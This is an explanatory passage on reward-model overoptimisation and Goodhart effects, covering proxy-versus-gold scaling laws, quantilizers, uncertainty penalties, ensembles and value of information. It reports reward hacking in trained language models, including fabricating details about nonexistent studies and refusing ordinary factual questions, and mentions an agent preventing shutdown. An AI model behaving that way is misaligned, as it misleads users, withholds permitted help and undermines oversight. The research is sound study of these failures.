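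The theorem relies mostly on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so that learning one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since knowing that people dislike blackouts rules out a huge number of outcomes at once. An extension of the theorem allows some generalisation by grouping outcomes into cells that share a reward, but the cells are still independent of one another. The bound also stays large only if every cell is hard to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that they would be, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But if the cells were so broad that a capable agent could reach any given cell half the time, the same formula would give a bound of only 18 bits. The theorem's relevance to real AI therefore depends largely on how compactly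 one can describe what people value.

The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum of the proxy, that the proxy never changes, and that there is no relation between which outcomes are attainable and which are good. Current training stops well short of an exact maximum, and developers can revise a reward when they see it failing. The paper proposes continual learning of preferences as a remedy.

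A second theorem, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent with limited optimisation. The agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting behaviour)

where the starting behaviour is a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy within that budget and some value of λ give the agent a higher expected true reward than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. The reason is that when λ is very small, the gain in true reward is roughly λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward across the starting policies. A proxy that is even slightly right about those policies will therefore help at first. The theorem does not give the right value of λ, and the gain could be tiny.

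### Proxy and true scores in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation increases. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by keeping the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

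The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score R was close to

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how fast the gain disappears. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it predicted the scores well.

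Larger proxy models lost value more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, since the score depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent normal noise alone would have let the score keep rising. Their design leaves out error from the gap between what people mark as better and what they really want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

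The curve does not always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) derived conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Experiments published in 2026 found a plateau, a fall after a peak, and a decline almost from the start.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models and scored them with two larger "gold" reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold score mostly plateaued, and it never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to the KL penalty. In single runs, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations under a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 under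 stronger ones, which supports their explanation but doesn't settle it.

Some behaviour got worse while the average gold score stayed flat. Models trained against one proxy, which rewarded confident detail, invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Those trained against another, which rewarded a show of diligence, stopped answering ordinary factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead. One of them left 98% of such questions unanswered, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Neither proxy checked facts. The general prompts used to measure the gold score rarely contained questions about things that don't exist, so a stable average was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

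In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to satisfy a weak AI judge improved and then got worse according to a stronger one. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the weaker judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. The stronger judge periodically graded the models on different benchmarks. For the largest model, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A fixed bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions, but the stronger judge is also an AI model, and its errors may change during training. Leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline, and the science score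 ended near 53%.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's accuracy fell from the earliest checkpoints, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. At step 45, the KL divergence from the starting model was only about 0.007 nats, so staying close to the starting model does not guarantee safety. These early figures come from only 84 questions, but accuracy also fell by 43 percentage points in the full comparison, which used 320. During training, the model's answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

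These experiments differ in their models, tasks, rewards and penalties, so they do not isolate what determines the shape of the curve. They do show that the problem also occurs with AI judges and written criteria, which many developers now use instead of an ordinary reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address how far a developer should optimise, given how much preference data the proxy learned from. In an idealised setting, they prove that the largest possible gain in true value grows roughly in proportion to

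√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The logarithm arises as it does in the optimizer's curse, because comparisons give information about only so many answers and the best of them improves slowly as their number grows. Once K exceeds log M, the extra optimisation has no more information to use and may only exploit errors. For best-of-n, this means that n should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

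To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could produce. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, however, growth in proportion to log M fitted about as well as growth in proportion to its square root. Either way, the benefit of data grows slowly. If the square-root formula is right, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

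Fresh data during training can bring a proxy back into line with what it is meant to measure, though perhaps not for long. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a proxy with an expert model's judgements. Each update corrected the proxy, but one that learned only from numerical scores was over-optimised again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was more resistant. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise reports diminishing gains from retraining reward models. It adds that reward models which reason before they score do better on validation tests, but that this advantage often reverses when a chatbot trains against them. Accuracy on ordinary answers may therefore poorly predict which proxy will withstand optimisation.

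### Optimising less hard

An agent that knows how its errors are distributed doesn't need a separate limit on optimisation. On the heavy-tailed test above, the corrected estimate is already higher for a project that scored 11 than for one that scored 20. Limits are useful when the agent or its designer cannot model the errors well enough to correct for them.

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is one such limit. It starts from a trusted source of actions, such as what a person might do, ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as great. For example, if one in a million actions from the trusted source would cause a disaster and q is 1%, each choice the quantilizer makes has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. This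 bound holds whether the proxy's errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed, and whether or not they are independent of true value. Choosing the highest-scoring of n samples from the trusted source gives a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

A quantilizer gains less than a harder optimiser when the proxy is accurate. If scores equal true values and follow a bell curve, the top 1% of actions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.01% average 4.0. Choosing from the larger group lowers the average value by 1.3 standard deviations but makes the limit on harm 100 times tighter. This limit weakens quickly if the agent applies the rule separately to each step of a plan. With q at 1%, a particular sequence of ten steps could become 100¹⁰ times as likely. Applying the rule to whole plans avoids this, but the trusted source must then already produce good plans occasionally,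 so a quantilizer based on what people do will rarely find a cure that no person would have tried.

Early stopping is simpler for a developer who can sometimes measure true value. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have saved about 3 points on the medical questions and 21 on the science questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the cheaper one, so the researchers ran it only every 20 steps. Measuring true value at least occasionally seems necessary, because the right stopping point varied so much. It came near step 200 on the science questions, at step 370 in one of Wang's runs, and before step 30 for the legal model. A developer who watches only an average may stop too late to prevent a narrower failure, such as the refusal to answer factual questions.

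Stopping early also limits what the agent can learn to do. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that very capable AI is attractive mainly because it might achieve things nobody knows how to do. The more a designer restricts the search to familiar behaviour, the less likely the agent is to find ways of doing them.

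## If nothing more can be learned, should the remaining uncertainty count against an action?

An agent may have corrected its scores for noise and have no further tests to run. Project A then has a corrected estimate of 9 points with a variance of 0.8 (the square of its standard deviation, 0.89). Suppose there is also a project C, with an estimate of 9.3 points and a variance of 3.2 after the same correction. C has the higher expected value, but the agent is less certain of it. An agent that maximises expected value would fund C, while one that penalises uncertainty might fund A.

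### One goal in place of many

The case for ignoring the remaining uncertainty rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent thinks that any of several goals might be the right one. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be their probabilities, and V₁(a), V₂(a) and so on the expected value of action a under each goal. Then

expected value of a = p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + …

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the goals, which is itself a goal. An agent certain of this averaged goal would rank actions the same way as the uncertain agent. The formula has no term for how widely the values spread around their average, so the spread cannot count for or against an action.

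For example, a household robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants the papers on a desk tidied, which would be worth 10 points. There is a 40% chance that the owner arranged them deliberately, and then tidying would lose 20 points. Tidying has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the robot leaves the papers alone. It would make the same choice if it were certain that tidying was worth −2, so the choice does not show caution about uncertainty.

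Michael Cohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argues that the caution we expect from an agent unsure of its goal really depends on the agent expecting to learn more. If the robot could ask its owner by giving up 1 point, it would ask, because it could then tidy only when tidying was welcome and expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points. If it expects no future observation to change its beliefs, it will choose whatever scores best on average, however unsure it is. Cohen therefore suggests that safety proposals built on uncertainty about goals should refer instead to expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects its later beliefs to diverge from its present ones. A comment on Cohen's piece describes the agent as acting as if someone had drawn its goal at random, using the agent's own probabilities, and would score it on that goal.

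The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that uncertainty about a goal matters only while there is something left to learn, but raised two other problems. It seemed hard to write a list of possible goals that is sure to include the right one, and hard to specify how observations should count as evidence for one goal over another, because no fact about the world settles which is right. Shah thought that if both problems somehow disappeared, maximising the average would be fine, even though the agent would then prevent people from switching it off. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to two earlier attempts to use this kind of uncertainty for safety and thought neither looked promising.

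Cohen also claimed that the expected information gain falls to zero "pretty fast". Shah objected that the theorem behind this claim does not establish a rate. Cohen replied that the total gain over all time should be finite, so the gain at time t should shrink faster than 1/t. This does not strictly follow, because a finite total forces the gains toward zero but still allows occasional larger ones. Either way, the agent will eventually stop learning much, and by then it needs a fairly good grasp of the right goal, though not a perfect one. Shah noted that a robot that cleans the house somewhat regularly is good enough, even if it never finds the ideal schedule.

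### Pursuing the likeliest goal

Averaging over possible goals can lead to behaviour that looks fanatical. Imagine a robot in the middle of a row of three squares. It has two possible goals, one that gives it a point for each turn on the left square and one that gives it a point for each turn on the right. The robot thinks the left goal is 50.1% likely and cannot find out more. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever, because a turn on the left is worth 0.501 points on average, a turn on the right is worth 0.499, and crossing wastes a turn in the middle.

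This resembles a Goodhart effect, since the robot ignores a goal that is almost as likely as the one it pursues. But this seemingly fanatical rule can be better on average than dividing the turns equally, even for someone who cares only about the right-hand goal and has to approve the rule before knowing which goal the robot will think more likely. If each goal has an even chance of coming out ahead, the rule gives this person a 50% chance of getting every turn, while an equal division guarantees slightly less than half of them.

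The argument depends partly on the two goals competing completely, so that nothing the robot does can serve both. If there were also a square worth 0.6 points a turn under either goal, standing there would be better than going left. In such cases an agent should maximise its average score across the goals rather than its score under the most likely one.

Each extra point is also worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that value grows with the square root of the number of turns, and the robot has 100 turns. Staying left is worth 0.501 × 10, or about 5 points, but dividing the turns equally is worth about 7. Few people would accept a world with twice as much friendship and no fun, and much of the fear of single-minded AI may come from the belief that human values have diminishing returns like these.

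The goals also use the same scale. If they didn't, a goal with a 1% probability and scores of up to 1,000 would outweigh a goal with a 99% probability and scores of up to 1. An agent that considers many goals will tend to concentrate on those that offer huge scores for little effort, an effect similar to the winner's curse. Rescaling the goals prevents this, although every method of rescaling introduces its own distortion.

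Finally, taking the average assumes that the correct goal is on the list. If an agent's designers list ten measures of a factory's output and none includes the workers' safety, the average will leave out safety too. The problem is milder when the agent favours simple goals, because what people want is probably complicated and will start with too low a probability.

An agent should handle shared benefits, diminishing returns and unequal scales by improving how it averages its measures of value, rather than by penalizing uncertain actions. A missing goal is harder to deal with, because the agent calculates its uncertainty from a list that omits that goal. For example, ten measures of output that all ignore safety might give a dangerous machine almost identical scores, so the agent would calculate little uncertainty about using it.

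### A formula for caution

Developers who penalise uncertainty have mostly relied on rules of thumb. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the common ones from a single formula. It starts from the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, so β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of divergence. The best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. An extra point of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7 when β is 1, but by only about 1.1 when β is 10.

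Now suppose that the reward is uncertain and follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². What single number should replace r?

For the pessimistic answer, imagine an opponent who can replace the agent's beliefs about the reward with worse ones, but pays β points for each nat by which the new beliefs diverge from the old. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can achieve, counting both the average reward under the new beliefs and the payment. With a normal distribution, the opponent's best move is to slide the whole bell curve down by some distance d. This lowers the average reward by d and costs β × d²/(2σ²), so the total is

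μ − d + βd²/(2σ²)

It is lowest when d = σ²/β, which gives

pessimistic effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

For distributions of any shape, the same reasoning gives −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)).

The optimistic answer treats choosing as a kind of inference. Suppose that an answer succeeds with a probability proportional to e^(r/β), and ask which answers the model would have given if it succeeded. The effective reward becomes β × log(average of e^(r/β)), which for a normal distribution is

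optimistic effective reward = μ + σ²/(2β)

Uncertainty now helps, because the chance of success rises more and more steeply as the reward increases. When β is 1, an answer with equal chances of scoring 8 and 10 is about 54% more likely to succeed than one that is certain to score 9.

Uncertainty alone justifies neither the minus sign nor the plus sign. The minus sign comes from assuming that the agent should prepare for its beliefs to be wrong in the worst direction, and the plus sign from assuming that success grows exponentially with reward. If the agent keeps the original training objective and averages it over its beliefs, the effective reward is μ. The plus sign also can't be justified here as a way to encourage exploration, because there is nothing left to learn.

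The formula also uses β to set both the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the opponent's penalty for distorting the agent's beliefs. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two penalties could have different weights, but use the same one for simplicity. This has some appeal, because a developer who lowers β to optimise harder will automatically penalise uncertainty more. But using the same weight is a convention, and it leaves open how cautious the agent should be.

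### Three rules from one formula

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble, a group of reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty:

- the mean;
- the worst case, which is the lowest score that any model gives;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ.

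The mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty all follow from the pessimistic formula. As β grows, the opponent distorts the distribution less, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, the penalty on distortion vanishes, and the effective reward approaches the lowest score. For a normal distribution, the formula gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

For example, suppose four models score an answer 9 and a fifth scores it 4. The mean is 8 and the variance is 4.

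| β | Exact pessimistic formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | −12 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation when β is large. When β is small, the penalized score can fall far below all five scores in the ensemble, and no belief based on those scores would justify a value that low. A variance estimated from five models is also typically off by about 70%, even if their scores follow a normal distribution.

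The exact formula also has a weakness when the uncertain reward has a heavy lower tail. The average of e^(−r/β) is then infinite, so the formula penalizes the action without limit. Hahami and colleagues suggest using quantiles in such cases, for instance by judging an action on the average of its worst few percent of outcomes.

### What caution costs

When β is 1, the penalty lowers project A from 9 to 9 − 0.8/2 = 8.6, and project C from 9.3 to 9.3 − 3.2/2 = 7.7. The agent funds A and gives up 0.3 points of expected value. It would make the same choice for any β below 4.

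If the agent's beliefs are accurate, C is the better project about 56% of the time. Over a thousand independent choices like this one, a cautious agent would end up with about 300 fewer points on average. It would almost never make up that difference by luck, because the standard deviation of the total is only about 63 points.

Someone might still have a good reason to prefer A. Suppose that a charity must close if its project turns out to be worth less than 6 points. The chance of that is about 3% with C and 0.04% with A. If closing did as much harm as losing 20 points, C's expected value would fall to about 8.65, while A's would stay just under 9. In that case, the original points did not cover everything the charity valued. Once it counts the harm of closing, ordinary averaging favours A without a separate penalty.

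Doubt about the agent's own assumptions is another possible reason. If C took the same rough test as project B, it must have scored 26.5 to get a corrected estimate of 9.3. On the agent's assumptions, fewer than one project in a million would score that high, which suggests that the test is faulty. That is a good reason to distrust C, but the variance penalty does not reflect it. Under those assumptions, every project that takes the rough test has a remaining variance of 3.2, whether it scored 11 or 26.5, so the penalty subtracts 1.6 points from each.

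### Experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true value, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its judgements. The models in each ensemble shared the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

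When used to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a typical single model. With clean labels, the simple mean did about as well as the pessimistic rules. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell when the mean was used, but not when the worst case or the variance penalty was used. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline but prevented it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

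These results do not support tying the two uses of β together. One reinforcement-learning setup used a KL penalty of 0.01 with λ = 0.1, whereas the tied formula would give λ = 50.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined what makes an ensemble useful. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models of a given size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But reward models built from different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting model. Summaries chosen by a typical single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons. Those chosen by an ensemble built from one pretrained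 model won 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble built from five different ones won 90%.

All of those figures for ensembles come from the plain mean. The mean was usually the best rule Eisenstein and colleagues tried, or close to it, and using the worst case generally did worse than the other rules. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out the models' separate errors, with less, and less consistently, from pessimism.

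Even where a penalty helped, the experiments do not show that uncertainty should count against an action after the agent has corrected its estimates. The ensembles' scores were uncorrected, so the penalty may have helped only by offsetting some of the optimizer's curse, and a proper correction might have produced the same gain. Settling this would require correcting the scores first and then testing whether a penalty still improved the results.

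Researchers have also extended the worst-case rule to training without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several chatbots directly on preference data, works out the reward each one implicitly assigns to an answer, and maximises the lowest of these rewards.

### Two recent tests

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports a much larger benefit from a penalty. Its agent moves around a grid in which the goal pays 10 points. Trap squares pay 4 points of proxy reward but are harmful in truth. The agent divides the estimated value of each action by

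1 + (disagreement among five value estimates) + (disagreement among three simulated annotators)

where each disagreement is a standard deviation. On a 6 × 6 grid, this cut trap visits from about 16 per episode to almost none. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without acting on them left about 13.5. Discounting for disagreement among the value estimates alone left about 4, and for disagreement among the annotators alone, about 9.

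The design of the simulation explains much of this success. One annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement was highest on the squares the agent needed to avoid. The paper explicitly assumes that the expected gap between proxy and true reward has an upper bound that rises with uncertainty. But a trap might fool all real raters in the same way, and then their ratings would show no disagreement to warn the agent.

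It is also unclear whether the agent learned to do its task. Its final true return averaged −4.0, exactly what it would get by wandering for all 40 permitted steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's proxy return of 9.1, which would fit an agent that reached the goal.

Dividing by uncertainty has a further problem when values are negative, because it then raises an uncertain action's score instead of lowering it. An uncertain action worth −10, divided by 5, scores −2 and beats a well-understood action worth −3. The ranking also depends on where zero lies, which makes the rule unsuitable for most reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero.

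Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution early in training can make later over-optimisation worse. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from a reference model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and checked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of cumulative damage from over-optimisation rose from 31 to 43 to 146 with stronger initial penalties. They suggest that a strong penalty makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves later training fewer ways to improve them.

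This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure divides the proxy and true rewards by their starting values and adds up the gap between them, but only at steps where the proxy is ahead. It therefore ignores every negative gap, and in the least cautious run the gap fell as low as about −3 million at single steps. The explanation implies that the three models' answers should differ in randomness, but they were almost equally random before the further training. The runs with a stronger initial penalty also had a stronger penalty later, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It also tested a penalty for distance from a reference model, not one for uncertain rewards.

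### When the reward models are confidently wrong

A penalty based on disagreement cannot detect a mistake that every reward model makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such mistakes. In their dialogue data, about 8% of answers contained lists, and human raters showed no preference for them. After training against an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers contained lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became very short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is rarely false. The reward models probably shared these mistakes because training pushed the outputs far from the data they had learned from, where they all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

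*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure with several AI evaluators. Their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Adding evaluators would not necessarily help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, training converges on the best model for their biased average.

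Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can mislead. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part, with variance C, and a separate part of its own, with variance S. For an ensemble of J models,

variance of the average score's error = C + S/J

expected disagreement = S × (J − 1)/J

The shared part does not appear in the disagreement. Take two ensembles of five models, in which every model has a total error variance of 5. If C is 1 and S is 4, the average score has an error variance of 1.8 and the disagreement is 3.2. If C is 4 and S is 1, the error variance is 4.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble's average is less reliable, but its models disagree less, so an agent that penalised disagreement would trust it more and could end up worse off than one that used the plain mean.

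Further analysis of the same scores cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose all five models rate answers with lists 3 points higher than similar answers without them. The lists may add 3 points of value, or they may add nothing and all five models may share an error of +3. Both explanations predict the same scores. To tell them apart, the agent needs either an outside check on quality or an assumption about which errors are plausible.

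One such assumption is that scores are less reliable for unfamiliar answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises an answer more the further its internal representation in the reward model is from those of the starting model's typical answers. This can lower the score of a strange answer even if every reward model gives it a high score. It will also penalise answers that are unusual because they are very good. And it may miss a habit like the overuse of lists. In Eisenstein's experiment, the chatbot changed how often it produced lists, but a single answer with a list is not strange.

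An outside check also has errors, and random noise in a single check looks just like an error shared by all the reward models. Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks that work in different ways, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate AI judge. Comparing their results removes this noise if the two checks' errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. This is practical for mathematics but much harder for the helpfulness of advice, which no program can verify exactly. If no outside check is available, a developer can still limit how hard the agent optimises, for example by using a quantilizer, whose bound on harm holds even if every reward model makes the same mistake.

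## When is it worth paying to measure value better?

Besides correcting its estimates or penalising uncertain ones, an agent can sometimes learn more before it chooses. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the value an agent expects to get. But the information may add almost nothing to that value, even when the agent is very uncertain.

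### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can learn the answer to a question before choosing among several actions. Good assumed that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected value, and that learning the answer costs nothing and leaves the same actions available. He also assumed that the agent updates by conditionalization, which means that after learning an answer, it adopts the probabilities it had already assigned supposing that answer was true. The proof takes three steps.

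1. Call the action that looks best now f. Its expected value today is the average of its expected values after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is.
2. Whatever the answer turns out to be, the agent can still choose f. The best action at that point is therefore at least as good as f.
3. Since this holds for every answer, it also holds on average, so choosing after the answer is at least as good as choosing f now.

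In symbols, where E stands for a possible answer and EV for expected value,

sum over E of p(E) × (highest EV given E) ≥ highest EV now

The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the answer.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two equally matched horses, one of which runs better in rain and the other in sunshine. A bet wins $1 if the chosen horse wins and loses $2 otherwise. Without a weather forecast, either bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so it is best not to bet. With an accurate forecast, the bettor can pick a horse with a 75% chance of winning, and that bet is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = $0.25. A free forecast therefore raises the bettor's expected winnings from $0 to $0.25.

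### When free information can hurt

Most information takes money, time or attention to get, and an agent should seek it only if it is worth more than the resources spent. Even thinking about what one already knows takes time and attention. As Neth points out, nobody should deliberate for long before braking at a red light.

Good's proof also requires that the agent's actions do not alter what it is learning about. Suppose a collector has a painting appraised before making an offer, and the seller hears about the appraisal and raises the price. The collector might have done better without the appraisal, even if it was free and accurate.

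Neth's own objection is that the proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly, and a rational agent should not be certain of this. How someone's beliefs will change is an empirical matter, and a stroke or an ordinary lapse of reasoning could interfere. In the horse race, suppose the bettor fears mixing up which horse likes rain. Betting on the wrong horse is worth 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −$1.25. If the bettor puts the chance of a mix-up at q, hearing the forecast is worth 0.25 − 1.5q dollars, which is negative when q is above one in six. A bettor with a q that high should refuse the free forecast, even if the mix-up would never have happened.

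*Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth, 2023) gives a more familiar example. Neth prefers not to know students' names when grading their papers. A student's earlier marks are weak evidence about the new paper, but a grader may give them too much weight.

An agent that distrusts its later judgement can often do better by committing to a rule in advance than by refusing information. A bettor who could write down the right bet for each possible forecast, and rely on a friend to place it, would once again want the forecast. The objection to gathering information applies when an agent can neither trust its later judgement nor bind itself to a rule.

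Agents that don't maximise expected value, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes, can also turn down free information. Some decision theorists regard this as a reason to reject the decision rules these agents follow. Neth thinks their argument needs serious qualification, because maximising expected value can also require an agent to refuse free information if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly.

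### The value of checking project B

After correction, project A has an estimate of 9 points and project B an estimate of 6.2, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Suppose the agent will choose between them once and can learn B's true value first. The information would change its choice only if B turned out to be worth more than 9. There is about a 6% chance of that, and B would then beat A's estimate by 0.77 points on average. The check is therefore worth about 0.045 points.

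For normally distributed beliefs, the general formula is

value of a check = s × [φ(d) − d × Q(d)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the change that the check is expected to make to the estimate, and d is the gap between the two projects' estimates divided by s. φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and Q(d) is the area under the curve beyond d. The formula gives these values for the three projects, including project C, which has an estimate of 9.3 and the same remaining uncertainty as B:

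| Choice | What the agent learns first | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B's true value | 0.045 |
| A or B | B's score on the careful test | 0.023 |
| A or B | B's score on a second rough test | 0.00001 |
| A or B | A's true value | 0.0002 |
| A or C | C's true value | 0.57 |

The agent is equally unsure of B and C, but checking C is about thirteen times as valuable because C's estimate is so close to A's that the check could easily change the choice. A second rough test of B is practically worthless, since B would have to score above 23 to overtake A. An agent that decided what to check by uncertainty alone would treat B and C alike.

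Suppose learning B's true value lowers the agent's total by 1 point. The check isn't worthwhile for a single choice, but if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and the projects' values stay the same, one check improves every later choice. The total gain would be 0.99 points over 22 choices and 1.04 over 23, so checking B is worthwhile if the agent will make at least 23 choices, while checking C is worthwhile with just two.

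These figures are accurate only if the agent has estimated its own uncertainty correctly. If the correct standard deviation for B were 3 instead of 1.79, learning B's true value would be worth 0.28 points, about six times as much. An overconfident agent will therefore check too little, and an agent that is certain of a false estimate will see no reason to check.

### Learning about one's own values

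Good's theorem assumes that the agent's values are fixed and that it learns only about the world. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theorem to an agent that is unsure what it values. The paper uses a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which actions, events and outcomes are all propositions, so an agent can assign both a probability and a value to any of them. The agent can also split a proposition into more specific ones.

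London and Mohseni call this splitting "refinement". In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first each considers only sharing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realise they could share it in different ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want is better for both than any option they first considered.

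For a single agent, refinement splits an action A into two versions with values u₁ and u₂, which the agent will know only after reflecting. If p is the probability that doing A would have meant doing the first version, the value of A after reflection is p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂. London and Mohseni make two assumptions:

- The agent's present value for A equals the average value it expects to assign to A after reflection. It may expect to change its mind, but not in a known direction.
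- The agent is uncertain enough about the two versions that the chance of their being exactly equal is zero.

If the agent's best action, A, has two versions of unequal value, being able to pick the better one raises the value the agent expects to get, because the better version is worth more than a weighted average of the two. Suppose that a charity is opening a clinic and, without reflecting further, would toss a coin to choose between morning and evening hours. It believes that reflection would show one option to be worth 8 points and the other 4, but it doesn't yet know which. Reflection raises the expected value of the clinic from 6 points to 8.

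Refinement helps because the agent can choose which version of an action to take. If the charity couldn't control the clinic's hours and had no other project to consider, working out their value would not help it. Refinement can sometimes also settle a conflict between two values, such as honesty and compassion, by revealing a version of an action that is best on both. London and Mohseni show that when each round of reflection has the same cost and is expected to help less than the one before, the agent should continue until the next round's expected gain falls below that cost.

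A raw score from a flawed proxy usually violates the theorem's first assumption. An agent that values project B at its raw score of 11 can predict that better information will lower that value, because the corrected estimate is 6.2. Investigating might still improve the agent's choice, but the value it assigns to its best option would probably fall. If the agent corrects the score first, it no longer expects this drop, and the theorem can apply.

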